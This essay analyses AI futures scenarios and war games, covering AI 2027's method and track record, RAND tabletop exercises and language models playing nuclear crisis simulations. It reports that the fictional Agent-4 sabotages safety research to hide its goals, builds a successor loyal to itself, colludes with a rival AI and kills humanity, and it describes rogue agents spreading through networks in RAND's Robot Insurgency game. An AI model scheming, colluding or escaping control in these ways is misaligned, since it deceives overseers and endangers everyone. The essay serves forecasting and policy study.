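For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote out one future a period at a time. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Numerical models helped them choose dates for later milestones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

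They also drew on outside reviewers and on tabletop exercises, in which people play the decision-makers in an unfolding crisis. The scenario's front page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI policy and dozens in the technology. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page instead lists more than a dozen exercises that informed the scenario, over 30 run in all, and hundreds of reviewers. The reviewers included the sceptic Gary Marcus as well as people who worry a great deal about AI. The group also offered $100 for each error readers found and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

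In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and each model helps build the next. The last column of the table shows how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms, compared with human researchers working without AI.

| Date in the story | Latest model | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
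| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with most human researchers no longer useful | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person, but progress is only four times as fast because, as in the Take-off scenario, computing power for experiments runs short. China's government starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By September the Chinese project is two months behind.

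That month OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose its real goals. A whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese systems later strike a bargain with each other, disguised as a peace agreement. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

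In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and shuts it down once they have proof. OpenBrain builds more transparent models, and the government gives it other American companies' computers so it can keep its lead. People survive and settle the solar system, but a handful of them have gained enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

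Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first. They say the hopeful ending was harder because they wanted a good outcome and had to start from a difficult situation. This meant writing it partly backwards, a practice Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. They don't endorse many of the actions in it, and they consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic, a caveat that *AI 202X*, a later scenario, quotes. The hopeful ending is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen after a pause than the race ending is about what would happen without one. The difficulty of writing it may still be informative, because if careful writers struggle to get from September 2027 to safety, the best chances to change course probably come earlier.

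### The predictions and events through late 2026

The authors grade their own work by comparing how long a change took in the story with how long it took in reality. For example, the story had leading AI companies worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in April, reached that figure by October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

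AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best model scored 74.5% on a test of fixing real software bugs, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The paper estimated that the top American companies were no more than two months apart, whereas in the story OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months.

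In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The update also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. The estimate also depends on the choice of average. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% or more.

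Independent reviewers broadly agree. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario's largest revenue error was an underestimate. It predicted that the top company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by an unaffiliated consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions. By April 2026 it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind, with the rest just emerging or too early to test. One person chose and graded these predictions, so the count is rough. The consultant also noticed that predicted dangers were arriving before some of the abilities that were supposed to produce them, which matters to planners.

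The clearest example is hacking. In the story, OpenBrain's models become good hackers as a side effect of learning to code, and in January 2027 the company keeps Agent-2 to itself. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and in April 2026 it limited access to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch's comparison is useful because its forecasters had worked on *AI 2027* and expected slower progress. Afterwards, they moved their forecast for an AI better than any human coder by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

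The scenario's forecast was furthest off on China. By August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or given them high priority for computing power. Without such a national effort, OpenBrain would face much less pressure to keep going in September 2027.

The story's most important claim, that AI is making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, is also among the hardest to check. Lifland and his co-authors collect several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The speed-up for research as a whole must be smaller than for coding, because experiments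 still take time and computing power. Real progress is far behind the story's schedule if the low estimates are right, but could be on schedule if the high one is.

The record so far therefore supports the part of *AI 2027* based on extending trends. It provides little evidence yet about the part set in 2027, when *AI 2027* says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

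### Why a detailed story is improbable

Even a careful story will probably not come true as a whole, because the probabilities of its steps multiply, whether the steps are independent or build on each other. If a story has twenty steps and each is 90% likely given everything before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance of coming true.

How much this harms the story depends on how its steps are connected. If they are separate claims, about revenue, test scores and export controls for instance, a miss on one doesn't affect the others. A writer who is right 90% of the time will then get 18 of the 20 right on average, with a 96% chance of getting at least 16. But if each step depends on the one before it, the story will more likely than not have gone wrong by the seventh step, and everything after the first miss describes a world that never came about. Much of *AI 2027* up to 2026 consists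 of separate claims. The events of 2027 are closer to a chain, in which the theft intensifies the race, the race keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 builds its successor.

Writing step by step can also make a story move too fast. Imagine a project with five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. One month is the most likely length for every stage, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will have the project finish in five months. The chance of it finishing that quickly is only about 8%, and the most likely total is nine months. *AI 2027* acknowledges a related problem. It is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year for AI to surpass human coders, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030.

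Readers tend not to notice how improbable a story is, because detail makes it more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but when Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake.

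Professional forecasters made this mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways relations could end. In the same way, someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control may find it easier to believe after reading about stolen weights and a two-month lead.

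Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and he regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts. He argues that a story can still be useful if its broad pattern holds. The 2021 essay partly supports this. He was wrong to think that developers would train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy. But he was right that chatbots would lead to systems that reason at length and then to agents, and a company that had prepared for that sequence would have done well.

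However, "the broad pattern" is a vague standard that people can apply generously after the fact. AI propaganda was a major theme of the 2021 essay, and a government that planned around it would have prepared for a divided internet that did not appear. Planners should therefore decide in advance which parts of a story their plan depends on, then rewrite the story with those parts changed. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) does this with *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the real race. A policy that helps in both versions depends less on either one being right.

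### How a published scenario can change events

A scenario can affect the people it describes. *AI 2027* could help prevent the catastrophe it describes by alarming officials in time, or it could bring that catastrophe closer if they conclude that a race with China is inevitable and that they had better win it.

The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez says about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and she and Cox say the American vice president, JD Vance, read it. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. This attention does not establish that the scenario led any government or company to do something it would not have done anyway.

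The evidence that the scenario encouraged a race is just as thin. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* repeats a *Guardian* report that Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the AI arms race with China. One remark by one reader can only hint that readers may take away the story's rivalry more readily than its warning about losing control.

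Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories of inevitability narrow the policies people will consider. They compare three manifestos: one warning of extinction, one calling for faster development and one about the harms AI already does. *AI 2027* is not among them, and comparing texts cannot measure their effect on decisions. They also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all treated AI as inevitable, before *AI 2027* was published.

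The authors deny wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for avoiding the outcome. Their text might also affect AI systems directly, since developers train models on writing from the internet. *AI 2027* mentions that science-fiction tropes seem to find their way into AI behaviour, although its authors have since published a post entitled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

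A scenario becomes harder to grade if people heed its warning. Suppose *AI 2027* alarmed the American government into stopping the leading company in early 2027. The rest of the scenario's predictions would then be wrong because the warning had worked. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now avoid part of this problem by forecasting what would happen if AI developers went as fast as is technically feasible. A government slowdown wouldn't make that forecast wrong, but it would make it much harder to test.

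## Games in which people play governments and AI companies

Kokotajlo and his co-authors decided what everyone in *AI 2027* would do, including the Chinese leaders and the AI. A tabletop exercise divides those decisions among several people, and an organiser tells them what happens next. Someone playing a rival may do things that the author of a written story would not have thought of, such as turning down a deal the author would have had the rival accept.

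In some of these games, all the players are on the same team and discuss how to respond to an emergency. In others, teams compete, and each team's moves change the situation for the rest.

### An exercise from start to finish

The American research organisation RAND has run dozens of AI games in which all the players are on the same side. RAND used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the information warfare exercise, which RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as it went. In 2025 RAND began applying the method to crises involving AGI, in a series called "Day After AGI" that it runs through a programme named Infinite Potential. A game lasts two hours, is set 12 to 18 months in the future and needs at least ten players, who don't have to prepare.

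*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that opens with a huge cyberattack on the United States. The attack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, but nobody knows who is responsible.

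An opening like this gives everyone the same facts and a reason to decide quickly. But players who start after the attack can't prevent it, so they will probably ask for emergency powers and backup systems before they think of stricter testing for AI models. In some games, RAND corrects for this by asking players to work backward to what could have prevented the crisis.

The players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials of the National Security Council who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. Roles bring out conflicts that a single analyst might overlook. Someone playing the Treasury secretary, for example, has a reason to ask how people will buy food if the government shuts down the networks. But a player who has never worked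 in a department may caricature it.

The roles that designers leave out also matter. In Robot Insurgency, nobody plays China, an AI company or the rogue AI. Leaving out the rogue AI means RAND doesn't have to find someone who can play an AI more capable than any person.

Everyone in Robot Insurgency hears the same briefing, but in a game with rival teams, players can keep secrets from each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI in which teams can take secret actions. Secrecy makes players act on suspicion, as real governments do. A team that hears nothing about a rival's project may think the rival has given up or is hiding a breakthrough. The designers decide how easily spies can uncover secrets, which partly determines how much the teams will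 trust each other.

In RAND's games, the players then discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. Ready-made options save time in a two-hour game, but a group in a hurry may settle for one even if they are all poor. Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom to negotiate with each other and choose which technologies to develop.

In Intelligence Rising, an umpire decides what each move achieves, partly by judgement and partly by rolling dice. Dice stop the umpire from always choosing the most dramatic result, but they add noise. Suppose a team steals a rival's AI model on a roll of five or six, a one-in-three chance. Even if the players behaved identically in four games, the theft would fail in all four about 20% of the time (2/3 to the power of 4). The organisers could then easily conclude that theft hardly ever works.

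RAND wrote both turns of Robot Insurgency beforehand, so the game needs no such rulings. In the second turn, set a week after the first, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The players get this news whether they spent the first turn closing networks or preparing for war, so the game shows what a group would want to do but can't test whether it would work.

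In a debrief at the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions. The players can then explain their reasons, which are often more useful to planners than the decisions themselves. During the discussion, a notetaker records the central questions, the capabilities that players wanted and the "playbooks", or prepared response plans, that they lacked. RAND's notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied, so the record depends on their judgement. The lists also leave out costs, because players don't have to say what the government should give up to pay for each item.

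### What RAND's players wanted

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in closing down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was behind it, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

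Tracing the attack predictably emerged as a main need, because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The more useful finding is that different possible attackers call for incompatible responses, so a government that guesses wrong might make an enemy of the country whose help it needs most.

Once they knew about the rogue agents, all four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups thought a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, would help. Nobody played China, so this shows that the American side would want to make contact but not whether Beijing would respond. The two groups that discussed advice to the public could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous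 machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

All four groups recommended plans that relied on large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which the government would need to organise any response.

The four groups had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group came from government, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. Both groups wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, so that wish probably doesn't come from the habits of one profession. Differences between the groups are harder to interpret because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between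 runs.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI, first with an influence campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and they worried that state and local officials would face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

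RAND also reports that players concluded that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. The game is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be true. No player was a member of the public deciding what to believe, and the scenario required the campaign to work. A survey or an experiment would be better evidence. By contrast, someone could quickly check the worry about state officials by asking a governor's office whom it would call.

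RAND has combined other games into larger reports. For one, it used 26 games on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, to examine what people would need if technical control, economic stability and public trust in institutions all began to fail. Another covers 17 games held or set in Europe. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about job losses and economic disruption.

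| Scenarios | Games | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | two months from spring 2025 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

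Adding these numbers up could overstate the total, because RAND may have counted some games twice. Business and Civil Society appears in two rows with overlapping dates, and the European games may also overlap with others.

In the economic games, players feared that AI would displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment insurance could handle. Income tax receipts would then shrink just as more people needed help. RAND recommends that the legislature approve emergency spending powers in advance, with job losses above a set threshold as the signpost that triggers them.

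For that report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and had people review the result. The method makes sense for 26 sets of notes, but a summary of common themes could easily omit a point that only one group raised, such as the warning about telecommunications in Robot Insurgency.

The larger difficulty is that every Infinite Potential game is set in a future where AGI has advanced faster than governance. RAND could not use 26 games, or any larger number, as evidence that governance will fall behind, because the games assume it. RAND can learn which parts of government the players find most lacking in that situation.

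*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the advice players gave depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two groups could therefore disagree about policy because their forecasts differ, so it would help if the facilitator asked each player before the game when they expect AGI.

### Games between rival teams

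In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies over several rounds. In one version, the teams play the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their conclusions on the experience of three senior facilitators.

They describe twelve recurring patterns. Races to build AI tended to destabilise the game world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. The interests of companies and their home governments often diverged. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The most worrying pattern is that no team delayed deploying its AI.

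No team delayed in any of the 43 games, which is fairly strong evidence about the game if a team had a real opportunity to delay in each one. If teams had been willing to delay in 7% of games or more, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 games would have been less than 5%. But this result applies to people like these players, under these rules, and the rules may explain much of it.

In one version, a team won by safely developing a transformative technology, or by getting three points ahead of everyone else in budget, hard power, soft power or cyber power and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone lost if global stability fell to zero or if someone developed the technology without enough safety measures. A player who cares only about winning will treat a rival's safe success as no better than a catastrophe, because she loses either way, but few real leaders would see it like that.

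Suppose a team can deploy now with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. If it waits a turn, it can cut the chance of disaster to 10%, but there is a 50% chance that a rival deploys first, with the original 30% risk.

| Result | Deploy now | Wait a turn |
|---|---|---|
| The team succeeds safely | 70% | 45% |
| The rival succeeds safely | 0% | 35% |
| Disaster | 30% | 20% |

A player who wants only to win should deploy, because deploying gives a 70% chance of winning and waiting gives 45%. A leader who considers a rival's safe success 80% as good as her own should wait, because waiting also gives a 35% chance that the rival succeeds safely, and 45% plus 80% of 35% is 73%, which is more than 70%. With these invented numbers, anyone who values a rival's success at more than about 71% of her own would wait. So the same person could race in the game and hold back in office without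 being inconsistent.

The skill of individual players can also distort the results. In one game that Gruetzemacher umpired, the person playing China was experienced with the game and put large resources into secret moves while the other players were still learning the rules. A strong result for China in that game might have reflected the player's experience more than anything about China itself.

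The same thing can happen with temperament. If a cautious, well-organised person plays the American president and the United States slows down, an observer may conclude that American institutions encourage restraint. If that person plays China's leader in the next game and China slows down instead, the restraint probably came from the player. Organisers could test this by having players swap countries and play again, though they would remember the first game.

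Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is subject to bias. A facilitator recalling four years of games will probably remember one that ended in war better than one in which the teams negotiated inspections. Facilitators also act as umpires, so their memories are partly of their own rulings. A facilitator who believes that AI races are dangerous may rule that a rushed AI goes wrong, and later recall that rushed AI often went wrong.

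The AI Futures Project's exercises for *AI 2027* could have a similar problem. The players may well have improved the story by doing things its authors had not expected. But if the authors also chose the opening situation and judged the results, the games don't independently confirm the story.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI could change relations between countries. Players act as national leaders who try to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND drew lessons from designing the game as well as from playing it. Designing such a game can be informative because the designers have to decide how a country turns AI into wealth or military strength before anybody can play. If two experts on the design team can't agree on that rule, they have found a disagreement about the real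 world.

### What a game can establish

RAND's Rich Girven argues that such games bring structured feedback to an area of policy that is still largely speculative. They do, but the feedback comes from the players rather than from real events. If every group chooses to shut down the power grid, planners learn something about how people respond to that briefing, but not whether a president would do it or whether it would stop the AI. Researchers have measured how well role-players predict decisions in past conflicts, but there has been no AGI crisis to compare these games with.

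Planners can trust a game much more when it uncovers a gap in the government's preparations, because they can check the gap without the game. If nobody in the room knows who has the power to turn off a cloud company's servers, a lawyer can read the statutes and find out. If nobody has that power, it doesn't matter that the players were mostly think-tank analysts or that the cyberattack was far-fetched, because the players only had to raise the question.

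An analyst working alone might have found the same gap, as in Mengesha and colleagues' example of the escaped model. A game has the advantage of putting the people who would have to act in one room, where each can discover that the others were counting on her to do something she can't.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials found that they depended on the information the AI developer chose to share. They also needed other countries' help with risks that crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. The exercises can't show that a real company would withhold information, but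 officials have good reason to check before an emergency whether any law or contract obliges it to share.

Running a game more times helps to find gaps in plans, provided that the groups differ. Suppose a quarter of groups would notice that an attacker controlled their communications, which was the rate in Robot Insurgency. A single game would then have a 25% chance of revealing the problem, four games 68%, and ten games 94%. This calculation supports RAND's choice to keep its format short and simple, which it made partly so that it could run the game with many different audiences. Planners also shouldn't rank needs by how many groups mentioned them, because a problem that only one group noticed could ruin every group's plan.

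The calculation fails if all the groups overlook the same thing, and the way organisers recruit makes this quite likely. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then widened the search to agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees or RAND's AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. RAND deliberately included some people who lacked technical knowledge. Even so, an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy is less likely to spend two hours on a game about it, but may be the one who delays the response in a real crisis. Engineers who run power stations, or mayors who would have to keep a city supplied with water, might also notice things that national security officials don't.

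To learn whether a measure would improve decisions, organisers need to compare games played with and without it. RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as giving players a tool that quickly identifies the attacker. A proper test would give the tool to a random half of the groups and keep everything else the same.

Even then the sample would be small. In an experiment with 16 groups, eight with the tool and eight without, seven of the groups with the tool might choose to cooperate with China against the rogue AI, compared with four of those without it. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in its favour about 14% of the time. An experiment of this size would need at least 160 players, more than three times as many as the four published runs.

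Organisers could save people's time by having a language model play some of the roles. In a July 2026 exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. An AI agent is available at any hour, but it is hard to know how closely its decisions resemble a real government's.

Planners can use games to find questions that nobody in the room can answer, by running a few varied games and then giving each question to someone who can answer it. They would do better to spend money on a second group of players with different jobs than on a more elaborate scenario. They should be much more careful with general lessons about how rivals behave, including that everyone races, unless the result recurs with different players and rules.

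### Exercises inside AI companies

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI, according to an October 2026 Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). They think the most likely case is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

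The Axios report is mostly about politics, though some retellings, such as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, emphasize stopping a runaway AI. According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and that the open models already in circulation would make this difficult. These assumptions could shape a company's plans as much as RAND's premises shape its games, but outsiders cannot examine them.

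The companies could run much better technical exercises than RAND can, because they know how their models behave, who is on call at night and how long it takes to shut down a data centre. They could tell governments which problems they found without publishing those details. Better still, company staff and officials could play together in their real jobs, with the staff deciding what to disclose and when. In such a game, the European officials could have learned whether a developer would tell them what they needed to know, instead of relying on a facilitator's guess.

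## Games in which language models play the actors

In the congressional exercise, an AI agent played one role, the Chinese government. If language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play every role, organisers can run a game hundreds of times, then change one condition and run it hundreds more times. Few organisers could recruit enough people to do this. Unlike people, models also start each game with no memory of the last one.

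Planners also use models as umpires and as simulated experts who help to build scenarios. Models are cheap to run, so the hard part is deciding what the results are evidence of. In a game about today's governments, the models need to choose as people would, but in a game about AI escaping control, they need to choose as a future AI system would, which could be quite different. Even if a model did one of these well, a thousand runs might not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

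### Setting up a crisis game

The most widely reported games of 2026 are about nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Each model receives a role prompt describing the leader it plays. President Alpha is cautious, worries about looking weak and has more warheads. Premier Beta is unpredictable and has the larger army. The prompt also includes an intelligence report on the rival and describes one of seven crises, such as a contest over rare minerals.

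A model can use information about earlier turns only if the software includes it in the prompt. Payne's program showed each player what its opponent had announced and then done over the last five turns. Serious betrayals stayed visible longer, fading by about 15% a turn.

In every turn, the model first assesses the situation, then predicts its opponent's next move. It then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides act at once, picking from 30 options that range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a side's action reaches the nuclear options, it has a 5% to 15% chance of being accidentally escalated by one to three steps, and only that side learns it was an accident.

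The program then awards "territory" to the side that acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points wins the game.

### How much the rules decide

Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the "limited nuclear use" step, and in 76% a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on cities. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini deliberately chose one, and accidents turned two smaller escalations by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder.

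King's College London, where Payne works, announced that nuclear strikes were threatened in 95% of games, while the paper describes the 95% as actual use. The measure is somewhat imprecise, because two of the steps above "limited nuclear use" are threats and an accident could push a player past that threshold. The 95% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike.

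GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular crises, so the stakes changed too. In one of the deadline crises, the player reads that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would be a better test, and it takes little effort when the players are models.

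The scoring matters at least as much. A side that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes as much or more, and the players could see the territory score. The complete absence of concessions may therefore be due more to the rules than to the models.

A game that instead penalised escalation had the opposite result. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, which George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia for five turns against 15 NATO defence attachés. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The penalty, set in the prompt, was based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and staged footage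 of the boarding. It never made a direct nuclear threat.

Two other studies asked models for a single decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told nine models that they were advising a nuclear power in a strategy game, that its leaders expected to win, and that the enemy could not retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts, about half of them crises that could escalate. The models were not playing for a score. The study varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

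| Study | Incentive | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | The more aggressive side gains territory | Up to 95% of games |
| Touchent | A strike wins at once, without retaliation | 100% of GPT-5.2's runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Under 2% of answers about escalation, for every model |
| Wolfe | The prompt penalises escalation | None in one game |

Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers, which explains part of the gap between their figures. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, so if the choices were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would produce it in about 47% of games, and a chance of about 9% would produce it in 95%. But Touchent counted single decisions, as Jensen and colleagues did, and both studies tested GPT-5.2. The model always launched in one study and almost never in the other, which suggests that the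 set-up can matter more than the choice of model.

### Whether the models behave like people

After the Arctic game, the attachés and outside experts on Russia judged how realistic ChatGPT had been. They recognised its mix of legal claims, deniable sabotage and military pressure, but thought it too rational and predictable. They said real Russian leaders take more dramatic risks. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty and partly to a prompt that described Russia's institutions in more detail than Putin's personality. No human team played Russia, so the experts could not compare ChatGPT's moves with those of human players in the same role.

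An older study did make that comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams facing the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But this count treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

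The models were worst at simulating disagreement, which is much of the reason for bringing several people together. Their simulated players made short statements and mostly agreed, in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did.

Newer models do respond to the role, at least when the role is a country. On average, the models Jensen and colleagues tested chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. The researchers also read a smaller set of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The study had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the newer models are closer to real decision-makers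 or just more sensitive to a country's name.

### Simulated experts and simulated policies

Models can also replace the experts who build scenarios. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model play five experts planning Germany's energy transition to 2050. The panel settled on 15 factors with three possible states each, which gives over 14 million combinations. It then scored each pair of states from −3 to +3, where a positive score means that one state makes the other more likely. Morphological analysis also works through pairs, but it only allows each pair or rules it out.

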